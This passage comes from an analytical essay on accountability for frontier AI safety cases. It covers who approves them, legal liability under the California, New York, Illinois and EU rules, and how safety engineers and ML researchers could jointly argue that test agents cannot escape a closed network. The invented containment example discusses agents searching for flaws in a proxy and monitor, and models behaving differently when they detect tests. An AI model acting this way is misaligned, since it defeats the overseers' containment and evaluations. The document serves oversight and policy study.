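| Named individual | Chief executive or a designated person | Leaders of the run, by job title | Kaplan, as Responsible Scaling Officer under earlier versions. Chief science officer and chief executive among those with vetoes in version 3.0 | The accord provides for a team and a board committee |
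| Stated competence requirement | None for the advisory group | Only what the job titles imply | Only what the job titles imply | No detailed standards for auditors in the accord |
| Veto | None for the advisory group. The board can reverse a decision | One for each senior reviewer | Chief science officer, chief executive, board and trust | Conditions for halting deployment. Google DeepMind and Meta also have them for development |
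| Independence from the product schedule | Board committee only | Weak. Safety staff report to a research leader | Board and trust | Board committee and outside auditor |
| Published signature | None required. OpenAI publishes its reasoning | None in the guidelines | The February 2026 risk report names only the company on its title page | Not among the accord's four layers |

AI developers' approval arrangements are weakest on competence. A British nuclear licensee would have to show an inspector how it established that the manager who approves a safety case is competent to do so. AI developers mostly rely on seniority, but someone can become chief scientist by building excellent models without ever having assessed a containment system.

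### Should a group approve?

The best reason to have a group approve the argument is that no one person understands all of it. OpenAI's safety cases cover training, containment and monitoring, and an expert in one of these may know little about the other two. A group is also harder to pressure, because an executive eager to start can wear down one reluctant colleague more easily than three.

The numbers favour a group too, at least on paper. Suppose a safety case contains a serious flaw, and each of $n$ reviewers has a chance $p$ of finding it and using a veto. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them stops the run is

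$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

In an invented example, one reviewer would stop 60% of runs with such flaws, and three equally good reviewers would stop about 94%. But if each reviewer also has a 10% chance of vetoing a sound run, three would block 27% of sound runs, compared with 10% for one.

Three reviewers can be more likely to find a flaw than one careful reviewer even if, as people often object, each pays less attention because they assume the others have read the document. By the formula, the group does worse only if each member finds the flaw less than about 26% of the time, which is less than half as often as the one careful reviewer would.

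Independence is harder to obtain. If all three reviewers read the same two-page summary and it omits the flaw, none of them will find it. If the research lead won't veto his own run and the head of safety won't overrule her manager, only the chief scientist might veto a flawed run, and the chance of stopping it falls back to 60%.

The other objection is that reviewers can each say they relied on another. If a run that three people reviewed goes wrong, the head of safety can say that she relied on the chief scientist for the training section, the chief scientist can say that he relied on her for containment, and both might be telling the truth. In the Nimrod case, several people had put their names to the work, and many of them had relied on somebody else to read it.

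OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by making the leaders of a run accountable for the safety case whatever the reviewers decide. The leaders are the right people to ask about the run, but they can't explain why the reviewers let it go ahead. A reviewer who doesn't use a veto hasn't necessarily said that the run is safe, because she may have been away.

A company could keep each reviewer's veto and still require one named person to approve each run. It could also have reviewers record which parts of the safety case they had read and which they had accepted without reading. If all three reviewers had accepted the containment section without reading it, the person approving the run would know before the run started.

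## Who would be legally answerable if a frontier AI safety argument were wrong?

OpenAI can give a lower rating to a manager whose safety case turns out to be wrong. Courts and regulators can impose much heavier penalties, but mostly on the company. Three American states now have laws against false safety claims by frontier AI developers, but none of these laws imposes fines on the person who wrote or approved the claim. Individuals face more legal risk under older, more general law, such as negligence.

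### A false claim about a filter

Suppose a large developer in California releases a model with a system card stating that a filter blocks 99% of requests for help with making chemical weapons. The true figure is 80%. A man gets the help he wants, releases a poison in a railway station, kills nine people and seriously injures 70.

The error is bigger than it looks, because an attacker can try again. If the filter blocks a share $s$ of requests, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ requests gets through is

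$$1 - s^n$$

With ten attempts, this is about 10% for the filter in the system card and 89% for the real one.

Four parties contributed to the claim: the company, the vice-president who approved the release, the researcher who wrote the section on the filter, and an outside firm that reviewed it. What happens to them depends a lot on why the number was wrong.

- **Honest error.** The researcher tested the filter in 40 languages by the usual method. The testing software, which the whole field used, had a fault that counted some harmful answers as refusals.
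- **Negligence.** She tested it only in English, although a third of the model's users write in other languages. Nobody asked her about this.
- **Knowing falsehood.** Her draft gave the figure as 80%. The vice-president changed it to 99% to avoid delaying the launch and told her to leave it alone.

### What the company would face

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The rule applies beyond the documents the Act requires, so it could also cover a blog post. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were "reasonable under the circumstances".

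The exemption applies only if both of its conditions are met. The company would probably escape a penalty for the honest error, but probably not for the English-only test, because the researcher believed her number without good reason. The knowing falsehood meets neither condition.

The claim also has to concern a "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in one of three ways, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. One of the three is giving expert-level help with a chemical weapon. The definition depends on the risk rather than the actual harm, so the claim would still count if the attack had injured only three people. But the Act covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If the filter had been meant to stop human hackers from getting advice, a false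 claim about it might fall outside this rule.

The maximum penalty is $1 million. Legislators' changes to the bill included cutting the maximum from $10 million and adding the good-faith exemption, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. According to another analysis, for the California Legislature, the penalty applies to "large" frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers are also forbidden to make false statements about catastrophic risk, but this penalty does not apply to them.

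New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its original version prohibited "knowingly" false statements, as the National Law Review reported, which would have excused the English-only test. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies the Californian rule, including the exemption. The amendment therefore made the law easier to break, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that it also cut both maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

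Illinois has the same rule in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its penalties match New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Since August 2026, Article 101 of the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. The Commission must find that the company acted "intentionally or negligently", so the honest error would again go unpunished. Grounds for a fine include breaking the Act's rules, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, and answering a Commission request with misleading information.

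| Law | In force | Who can face the penalty for a false claim | Maximum | Duty or penalty for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Large developer | $1 million | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large developer | $1 million, then $3 million | None, though the company has to name contacts |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Large developer | $1 million, then $3 million | The lead auditor signs the audit report |
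| EU AI Act | Fines for these models since August 2026 | Provider of the model | 3% of turnover or €15 million | None, though a voluntary code asks companies to assign roles |

None of the American penalties goes to the 79 victims. In each state, only the attorney general can seek them, and the New York and Illinois laws expressly create no right for anyone else to sue. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California's law has no such disclaimer.

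The victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence, which the New York Act leaves intact. They would argue that the company was careless to release the model with such a weak filter, and use the system card as evidence. They probably wouldn't claim that the card misled them, since they had never read it. The company would blame the attacker, and the Act preserves its right to argue that someone else is responsible. But American courts generally don't excuse a defendant because a criminal did what the defendant should have guarded against. It would also be hard for the company to argue that the poisoning was unforeseeable, because it had built a filter to prevent it.

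A negligence claim over the honest error would usually fail, because the company took reasonable care. The company might still be liable in the EU, where the revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, without proof of fault. In most cases, a manufacturer can still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

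### The individuals in the AI statutes

The AI laws do mention a few individuals. In New York, a large developer has to file a disclosure statement naming a point of contact and two substitutes, who are responsible for receiving the government's questions but do not have to know whether the filter works.

New York and Illinois also define a frontier developer as a "person" who trains a frontier model, and a "person" can be an individual. A court would almost certainly take this to mean the employer of the engineer who started the training run, although read very literally it could describe the engineer herself. Even then, the penalty could apply only to a developer with revenue of over $500 million.

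The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary but goes further than the state laws. Its safety chapter calls for companies to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four roles: overseeing risk management, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring the owners, and providing assurance that the process works. In one acceptable arrangement, a board committee oversees, the executives who run research or products own the risks, and a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them. The head of internal audit might provide the assurance.

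This division is useful because it gives an investigator somewhere to start. In our example, the vice-president owned the risk, and somebody else should have asked where her 99% came from. But the Code attaches no personal penalty to any of the roles, and a company can fill them without publishing the names. OpenAI's governance framework states that the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

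New York could in theory add a personal duty without passing another law. The state's Department of Financial Services enforces much of the RAISE Act and can make rules to implement it "as needed", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's law gives its agency no such broad power. The New York department already makes banks and insurers file a yearly cybersecurity notice signed by both their highest-ranking executive and their chief information security officer, and it might want something similar for AI. Developers would probably argue that the power to implement the Act doesn't include adding a signature requirement that legislators left out.

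### The vice-president who approved the release

American law holds executives personally liable for wrongs they take part in, though not for everything their company does wrong. A 1986 California case, *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association*, closely resembles our example. A condominium resident put up outdoor lights during a run of burglaries. The directors of the owners' association ordered her to remove them, and an intruder attacked her after she switched them off. The state's Supreme Court let her sue the directors personally, on the basis that they knew of a specific danger and failed to act reasonably.

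The vice-president who changed 80% to 99% knew of a specific danger in much the same way. In the English-only version, the error was honest, and she knew only that a colleague had given her a good number. Her lawyers would argue she was entitled to rely on a specialist, and they might well win, unless something in the file should have made her ask about other languages.

She could face a criminal charge for knowingly making a false statement. Involuntary manslaughter in California requires criminal negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness. A prosecutor would also have to convince a jury that she caused deaths that another person intended, which would be difficult. Companies are easier to prosecute. In 2020 the electricity company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its equipment started the Camp Fire in northern California. It was fined about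 $3.5 million, and no executive was charged.

Securities law is a more practical threat to the vice-president. Federal rules prohibit false statements about important facts in connection with buying or selling shares, including shares in private companies. The person making the statement must have known it was false or been reckless about whether it was true, so a claim would normally fail in the first two versions. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the "maker" of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over it. That could be the vice-president, but usually not a researcher whose draft she can overrule. The government can also pursue people who knowingly spread someone else's false statement. Any damages would go to investors, not to the people in the station.

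### The researcher who wrote it

The researcher is legally responsible for her own negligence, even at work. In practice, the victims would sue her employer, which is also responsible for what she does in her job and has far more money.

If they did sue her, section 2802 of California's Labor Code would normally require the company to cover her losses from doing her job or following instructions. This includes unlawful instructions, unless she believed at the time that they were unlawful. In the third version, she could lose this protection if the vice-president told her to help prepare the 99% claim for publication and she did so believing that it broke the law.

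Her safest course would be to report the change, which SB 53 protects. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), an employee may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over her, or colleagues with authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists. She needs reasonable cause to believe she is revealing a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, and a false system card could be both. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue and recover their legal fees, so this is the part of the Act that an individual can most easily enforce.

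Illinois adopted similar protections, while New York's final Act has none, as DLA Piper (2026) points out. However, New York's general labour law protects workers, including researchers, who report illegal or dangerous conduct.

These reports can also make it harder for executives to deny that they knew about a problem. The text that the Illinois General Assembly considered before enactment would require a large developer to share anonymous internal reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for anyone accused in the report. An executive who received a report that the filter blocked only 80% of requests could not claim that nobody had told him.

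### The outside reviewer

California legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, so the Act protects the reviewer less than the researcher. The reviewer also faces no penalty under the Act.

An American reviewer can still be liable for negligence. Many state courts follow the principle that someone who takes on work to protect others may have to pay for injuries that result from doing it carelessly, for example because people relied on the work. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corporation* (1969), a California appeal court let a shopper sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* over shoes that she said were dangerously slippery. The publisher had neither made nor sold the shoes, but the magazine had given them its seal of approval.

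A reviewer who told the vice-president the testing was sound, without noticing that it was all in English, might be in a similar position. A reviewer who asked for the test data and received a forged table would have a good defence. A reviewer can also limit by contract what it owes the developer, but that contract does not necessarily bind a stranger in a railway station.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The lead auditor must sign the report to certify its results. The auditor must also assess whether the company has made senior staff responsible for its internal controls and given them enough power to carry out that responsibility. In our example, this assessment might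 reveal that nobody could stop the vice-president from changing the number.

The lead auditor's signature certifies the results of a compliance audit, not that the model is safe. But she has to report whether the developer substantially complied with the section of the Act that requires the audit, and that section also bans false statements. She could therefore find it hard to ignore whether the filter blocks 99% of requests. The Act lists a penalty for a developer that fails to arrange an audit, but none for an auditor who signs a bad one. A victim or client would have to rely on the general law against her, and nobody could strike her off, because a lead auditor needs no licence comparable to a structural engineer's.

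### The White House Accord

The voluntary accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 would add little to the victims' case. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord does ask each board to have an independent committee follow up the auditors' findings. As the National Law Review observes, it does not specify what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem, and the companies do not have to publish the audits. A committee could receive a report that the filter was untested in most languages, ask management for a plan and let the launch go ahead without breaking the accord.

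The accord may still matter in a lawsuit. The victims' lawyers could argue that six leading companies had agreed on what a careful developer does, and that the defendant did less. Courts often treat an industry's own practices as evidence of reasonable care, though not as conclusive proof. The accord also suggests that it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time".

### Senior managers in British banks

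Britain faced a similar problem after the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or blaming collective decisions. This led to the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and later spread to most other financial firms.

Before a firm appoints someone to one of its most senior posts, it must satisfy the regulators that the candidate is fit for the post and get their approval. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what they are in charge of. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator looks up who was responsible for that area. It can fine or ban that manager if she did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. The regulator has to prove that she failed to do so. Parliament had first planned to make managers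 prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped this before the regime began.

In 2023, for example, the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of Britain's two main financial regulators, fined Carlos Abarca £81,620. He was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, when it moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018. The move went badly, and many customers could not get into their accounts. Abarca had relied on the supplier's assurances that the system was ready without finding out enough about what they were based on. The regulator fined him for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that TSB managed the supplier properly, and did not accuse him of lying.

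Under a rule like this, our vice-president would have to explain the English-only test. She could defend herself by showing that she had asked how the researcher chose the test requests and received a sensible answer. If she had asked nothing, saying that she trusted the team would be a weak defence.

Fines like Abarca's have been rare, and his was far smaller than the £48.65 million that TSB itself paid. The official evidence does not show whether fines are rare because managers have become more careful or because regulators find cases hard to prove. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved people's behaviour, but firms have good reason to give their regulator favourable answers. Firms also complain about paperwork and slow approvals, and in 2025 the government proposed to halve the regime's burden.

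### Executive certification under Sarbanes-Oxley

The United States took a different approach after fraud at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that they have read it and that, as far as they know, it contains no untrue statement of an important fact. They also state that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have evaluated them recently, and have told the auditors about any serious weaknesses in the controls and any fraud by the people who run them.

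Section 906 adds criminal penalties for an executive who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the legal requirements. The maximum is 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million if the false certification was wilful.

The threat is large, but it applies mainly to people who lie. After the English-only test, our vice-president could truthfully certify that she knew of no error. The British approach would work better here, because it judges her by what she should have done. The American approach is better suited to the third version, where her signature under a number she had altered herself would be strong evidence against her. Certifying the controls might also help in the second version, if it led her to find out how her staff produce such figures before she signed.

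Knowledge can be very hard to prove. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act's certification rules. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty over a fraud of about $2.7 billion, and several testified that he knew about it, but the jury acquitted him in 2005.

### Proposals to do the same for AI

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or a more senior officer, to sign a yearly statement that the developer complied with the law. An earlier draft required the statement to be made under penalty of perjury, but legislators removed that penalty after the industry objected. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

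Its successor, SB 53, has no such signature. It also doesn't make developers liable for the harm their models cause, which SB 1047 would have done in some cases, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored both bills, wrote "No liability" at the end of one message announcing the change.

Federal proposals focus on companies and their evaluators. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue the developers of defective AI systems under federal product liability law. The FRONTIER Act would make leading developers accept embedded evaluators. DLA Piper also describes a proposal for the federal government to license "independent verification organizations", which large developers would hire as auditors. Virginia has ordered its officials to study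 the same idea. Licensing would partly fill the gap in the Illinois law, because an organisation that lost its licence could not move on to the next developer.

Britain is closer to applying its banking rules to AI, but only for firms that use it. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain what assurance senior managers need about the AI in their firms. A bank executive may therefore have to answer for the bank's chatbot under these rules, but the executive who approved the underlying model does not.

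An executive's personal duty is meant to make somebody ask about the other languages before the launch. Personal liability would not compensate the victims, because an executive cannot pay for 79 deaths and injuries. Her company can, which is a good reason to keep the company liable as well, as British banks are.

Critics also worry that capable people would refuse the job. The risk is greatest under a rule that punishes bad outcomes, because an honest error could then end a career. A reasonable-steps test protects a manager who asked the right questions and recorded the answers, and British banks have filled their senior posts under one. The test also encourages her to keep records she would not otherwise need, some of them useful and others serving only as a legal defence.

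The objection that worries me more is that an executive can avoid the laws' penalties for false statements by publishing vague ones. "The filter substantially reduces the risk" is true if the filter is 99% effective and arguably true if it is 80% effective. The state laws require summaries of risk assessments but not a figure for each safeguard. A personal penalty for false claims would make precise claims riskier to publish, unless the law also specified how precise they had to be.

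### Answering in public

A company can also have to account for a model without being sued. In October 2026 OpenAI appeared before an Australian parliamentary committee at a hearing about the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. This was accountability in Bovens's sense, with the committee as the forum.

A parliamentary committee can embarrass a company and recommend a new law, but it cannot award damages. It also has little power over witnesses who live abroad, so a foreign company can largely choose whom to send. The victims of our railway attack would want to hear from the vice-president who approved the release, but the company might send its head of public policy instead.

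## Are machine-learning researchers the right authors, and can anyone know enough to sign?

The researcher in the railway example tested her filter only in English. A safety engineer would probably have first asked who uses the model and in which languages, but might not have known how to test the filter. Machine-learning researchers write much of the argument in frontier AI safety documents, and several safety engineers think these arguments would not be accepted in their own field.

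### The safety engineers' criticism

Feakins and colleagues make the most detailed criticism. They object to the missing reasoning between evidence and claim, and also to how late AI safety cases begin. They compare AI models with aircraft engines. An engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing is only one of many steps. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions might include keeping weapons research out of the training data, or avoiding a design whose reasoning nobody can read. A researcher who first sees the model when it is finished can test it but can no longer make those choices.

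Feakins and colleagues also object to risk cases, which argue that a system is dangerous. An influential early paper on AI safety cases suggested reviewing a risk case alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, as Haddon-Cave proposed after the Nimrod inquiry. This objection is less convincing than their others, because rejecting risk cases as a replacement doesn't rule out using them alongside safety cases. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), by Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, supports a role for similar "counter-cases".

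These complaints are all about methods. Feakins and colleagues do not assess the qualifications of anyone who wrote an AI safety case, and they credit the researchers with rigorous testing. They want safety engineers and people who know frontier models well to work more closely together.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system, such as an autopilot, into eight steps:

1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather and the sensors.
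2. State what the system has to do.
3. Look for hazards.
4. Set safety requirements.
5. Check that those requirements deal with all the hazards.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
8. Complete the safety case.

According to them, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification. The engineers built what the specification called for, but the safety requirements did not address some hazard. Before the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had properly addressed the danger of a single faulty sensor.

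Testing a finished model is closest to verification. Finding the hazards and checking the requirements against them take human skill and experience, which a person can have without knowing any machine learning. Even "Guaranteed Safe" AI, a proposal that Bloomfield and Rushby consider better than most, explicitly covers only three of the eight steps, which don't include finding the hazards.

Verification is still an open problem for language models, though it may be solved for autopilots, so AI researchers aren't necessarily specialists in the easy part. Aviation engineers can verify software because they understand how it works. Nobody understands a large neural network in that way, so researchers have to test it from the outside, which Bloomfield and Rushby say gives very low confidence.

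Heidy Khlaaf comes closest to questioning competence directly. According to the AI Now Institute, where she works, she has led safety audits under IEC 61508 and other standards, on systems from drones to nuclear power plants, and she led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) say that AI technologists have "insufficiently shown the responsibility and rigor necessary" to decide how much risk from AI is acceptable in national security, including how many deaths.

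That claim is narrower than saying they can't write a safety argument. Khlaaf and West rely on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy a technologist's job ends with measuring a risk, and that society decides how much of it to accept. His rule would stop safety engineers, as well as machine-learning researchers, from choosing the acceptable number of deaths.

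Khlaaf and West also accuse AI developers of misusing the term "safety case". They object that Google DeepMind's framework describes a safety target as a result of a safety case, when the case should show that a system meets a target set beforehand. At the chemical plant, this would be like choosing the tank's pressure limit to suit the amount of vapour the valve can pass.

### What AI researchers can say in reply

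One reply is that safety engineers don't know how models behave, and some of them agree. Bloomfield and Rushby describe themselves as "neither AI researchers nor developers". In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) list gaps that engineers must close before they can assure autonomous AI systems as well as conventional ones. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by safety engineers at York, established practice depends on close control of a system and its surroundings, and handing human tasks to AI challenges this.

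A relief valve opens at the same pressure whether or not anyone is testing it, but a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. An engineer who had spent her career on valves might plan thousands of tests without realising that all of them could be misleading in the same way. She should therefore not write the safety case alone, but she could still be on the team, because a machine-learning researcher working with her would tell her about the problem.

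The knowledge needed to write a safety case may also be shifting. Until recently, a developer could often argue that its model was unable to do serious harm, based mostly on tests of the model. Barrett and colleagues expect such arguments to stop working for the most capable systems. Developers will then have to argue that monitoring and barriers would stop a model that was able to do harm. Safety and security engineers have worked on barriers for decades, though seldom against something that can look for gaps in them.

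Another reply is that nobody has long experience with systems this new, which makes it hard to follow IEC 61508's advice on competence for novel work. When Barrett and colleagues wrote a trial safety case, one of their controls had no precedent, so they could not rely on an expert in it.

Still, much of a frontier AI system is not new. Developers run models on ordinary computer networks, with passwords, administrators and managers under time pressure. A company can bring in people with long experience of all of these and reserve its caution for the part that is new. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether the company could recover. If nobody on the team has the relevant experience, those questions are a reason to prefer a small step that the company can reverse.

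Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that safety cases are the right tool. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A researcher whose job is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. The Nimrod safety case supports his view, because the people behind it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

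Feakins and colleagues answer that Greenblatt is describing safety cases done badly, and that a good one gathers evidence about risks throughout development. Bloomfield and Rushby share his worry, and name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of the method. They would have authors record defeaters, which are reasons an argument might fail, and answer each one. Khlaaf and West think this technique dealt with the criticism long ago. That seems too optimistic, because the technique works only if somebody wants to find the defeaters.

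A team can help by giving that job to someone who gains nothing from the release, much as OpenAI proposed with its dissent reports. This doesn't fully answer Greenblatt's objection, because if arguing for safety distorts judgement, it could distort a safety engineer's as easily as a machine-learning researcher's. A company that took this objection seriously might have the team report all the evidence of danger before anyone drafted a claim.

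It would still need an argument at some point, because evidence alone doesn't determine whether to release a model. Buhl and colleagues think that writing the argument down helps outsiders spot its shortcomings. They also list as an advantage that safety cases use the developer's own expertise, which is a reason to keep machine-learning researchers among the authors.

### Who could argue that agents can't get out?

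OpenAI needed the claim "agents under test cannot reach outside systems" to be true during the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face incident. An agent is a model that carries out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The test described here is invented.

A developer gives 1,000 agents a hacking exercise on a closed network. The agents need software libraries, so a proxy server downloads them from the internet if they are on an approved list. A monitor shuts the test down if it detects any other traffic leaving the network.

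The word "cannot" is already a problem. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that developers often can't make absolute claims like this, and have to decide how much confidence to attach to them. The safety case's authors might instead claim that "the chance that any agent gets out during a test is at most 1 in 10,000". Somebody then has to support that number, review it and take responsibility for it.

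| Task | What somebody has to know | Who is likely to know it |
|---|---|---|
| Argue the claim | Every route out of the network, including update servers and passwords left in files | Network and security engineers |
| | What these agents tend to try, and whether they behave differently when they recognise a test | Machine-learning researchers |
| | What harm could follow outside, and what could disable both barriers at once | Safety engineers |
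| | Whether this week's network has the same settings as the one the staff checked last month | The people who run the computers |
| Review it | How other closed networks have failed | A security specialist from outside the team |
| | Whether the evidence comes from agents as capable as these | A machine-learning researcher from outside the team |
| | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence | An experienced safety case reviewer |
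| Accept the residual risk | What the test is for, and whether a smaller one would do | The approver |
| | Who could be harmed outside the company, and how quickly staff could stop the test at 3 a.m. | The approver, with advice from lawyers and the night shift |
| | Which parts of the argument she is taking on trust | The approver |

Suppose the network engineers estimate that the proxy fails to contain the agents in one test out of 100, and that the monitor misses one escape out of 100. A machine-learning researcher writing alone might multiply the two figures and get the required 1 in 10,000.

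A safety engineer would ask whether the same fault could disable both barriers. Perhaps one administrator's password controls them both. If $p$ is the chance that a barrier fails and a share $\beta$ of those failures affects both barriers together, the chance of losing both is roughly

$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

With $p$ at 0.01 and $\beta$ at 10%, this comes to about 0.0011, or 1 in 925. The risk is more than ten times what the claim allows, and nearly all of it comes from the shared password. Barrett and colleagues recorded a similar doubt about their trial case, in which four safeguards would be sufficient only if they shared no weakness.

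The safety engineer's figure is probably wrong too, because the engineer assumes that the barriers fail by chance. A machine-learning researcher would point out that the agents may search for a way through them. Suppose the proxy has a flaw that only one agent in 1,000 would find. With 1,000 agents working independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 63%.

Someone who runs the computers could make the most useful suggestion, which is to copy the libraries onto the network beforehand and remove the proxy. Feakins and colleagues point out that safety engineers try to eliminate a hazard before they try to reduce it. Someone who came in only to write the argument might not know that the proxy could be removed.

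So machine-learning researchers and safety engineers are each suited to writing part of this argument, but either would be a poor choice to write all of it. Real cases can need other specialists too. Barrett and colleagues' trial case covered at least seven specialist fields, including human factors and configuration management. Some of the expertise may have to come from outside engineering. The Edinburgh Futures Institute notes on its blog that designing a safe car takes people who know how different human bodies get hurt.

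Specialists on a team can misunderstand each other's terms. A network engineer may call the test "isolated" because all traffic passes through the proxy, and a machine-learning researcher may take this to mean that it has no internet connection. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that "safety", "hazard", "risk" and even "model" have different meanings in different fields. One lead author should therefore read the whole case and ask contributors what they mean. She has to notice when two sections don't fit together, but she need not be the best specialist in anything. She could come from either field, if she has learned enough of the other. Khlaaf's career shows that one person can do both kinds of work, though a company may not find many people like her.

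### The personal understanding statement

The approver of this test can't be an expert in every row of the table, and the chief executive of a large developer will know even less about most of them. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) suggested that people in this position state what they understand, so that others can challenge it. In August 2026 Barrett and colleagues, including Bloomfield, turned the idea into a detailed method.

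A personal understanding statement is a decision-maker's short argument that she understands enough to make the decision. It accompanies an expanded safety case, called the understanding basis, in which the authors must also list simplifications that are not literally true and show that each is true enough for the decision. For example, the simplification "the two barriers fail independently" is not true enough if both barriers rely on the same password.

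The approver has to show that she understands four things, which Barrett and colleagues call the objects of understanding:

| Object | What it means for the test |
|---|---|
| The safety justification | Why anyone should believe that the agents will stay inside |
| The system in context | What is on the network, what connects to it and who runs it |
| The decision | What the test is for, and what follows if approving it is a mistake |
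| The choice of decision | Why she is being asked to approve this test instead of a smaller one, or none |

The last object can undermine the other three. She might understand every detail of a test that nobody needed to run.

For each object, she should be able to *reason* from the evidence to the claim, *explain* the argument in her own words, *predict* how it would hold up if something changed, *challenge* it by finding ways it could fail, and *revise* it by saying what would have to change to support the decision. An examiner could check whether she can predict by asking what happens if the team doubles the number of agents. With the flaw in the proxy, the chance that an escape route is found rises from 63% to about 86%. She doesn't need the exact figure, but she should realise that 1,000 more agents make an escape more likely.

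She does not have to understand every part of the argument herself. For each part, she says whether she has a direct grasp of it, meaning that she could reconstruct and defend it, or is relying on someone else. Barrett and colleagues call the second "warranted deference", and it requires her to know what the part contributes to the argument and to give reasons for trusting the people who wrote it. His job title alone is hardly a reason to trust the head of networks, but she could say that he has run the networks for nine years and that an outside tester found nothing he had missed.

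She also keeps a register of what she doesn't understand. Two entries might look like this:

| What she doesn't fully understand | How well she understands it | Does the decision depend on it? | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the proxy checks that a library is genuine | Only what the check is for | No, only on whether the check works | Records the gap and carries on |
| Why the researchers think only one agent in 1,000 would find a flaw | Partly | Yes | Gets an explanation, justifies relying on the researchers, or refuses approval |

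The register is the best part of the proposal because it gives an approver a place to admit what she doesn't know, which most sign-off forms lack. It also separates the gaps that don't matter from those that should stop her from signing. She is supposed to write down any vague unease about the argument and then look for its cause.

But a company's lawyers may dislike the register. If the agents escaped, an entry saying that the approver did not understand a crucial figure would be very useful to anyone suing the company. An approver who knew this might leave the register nearly empty, so a reviewer should be suspicious of one with few entries.

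### Two trials, neither with a real decision-maker

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two subjects. For the first, four people played roles at RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. The four had backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy, and worked over 12 weeks with a team leader and the method's developer. In the scenario, RobotCorp's chief executive wanted programmers to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5, and the team had to consider whether the agent could put harmful code into the robots, by mistake or on purpose.

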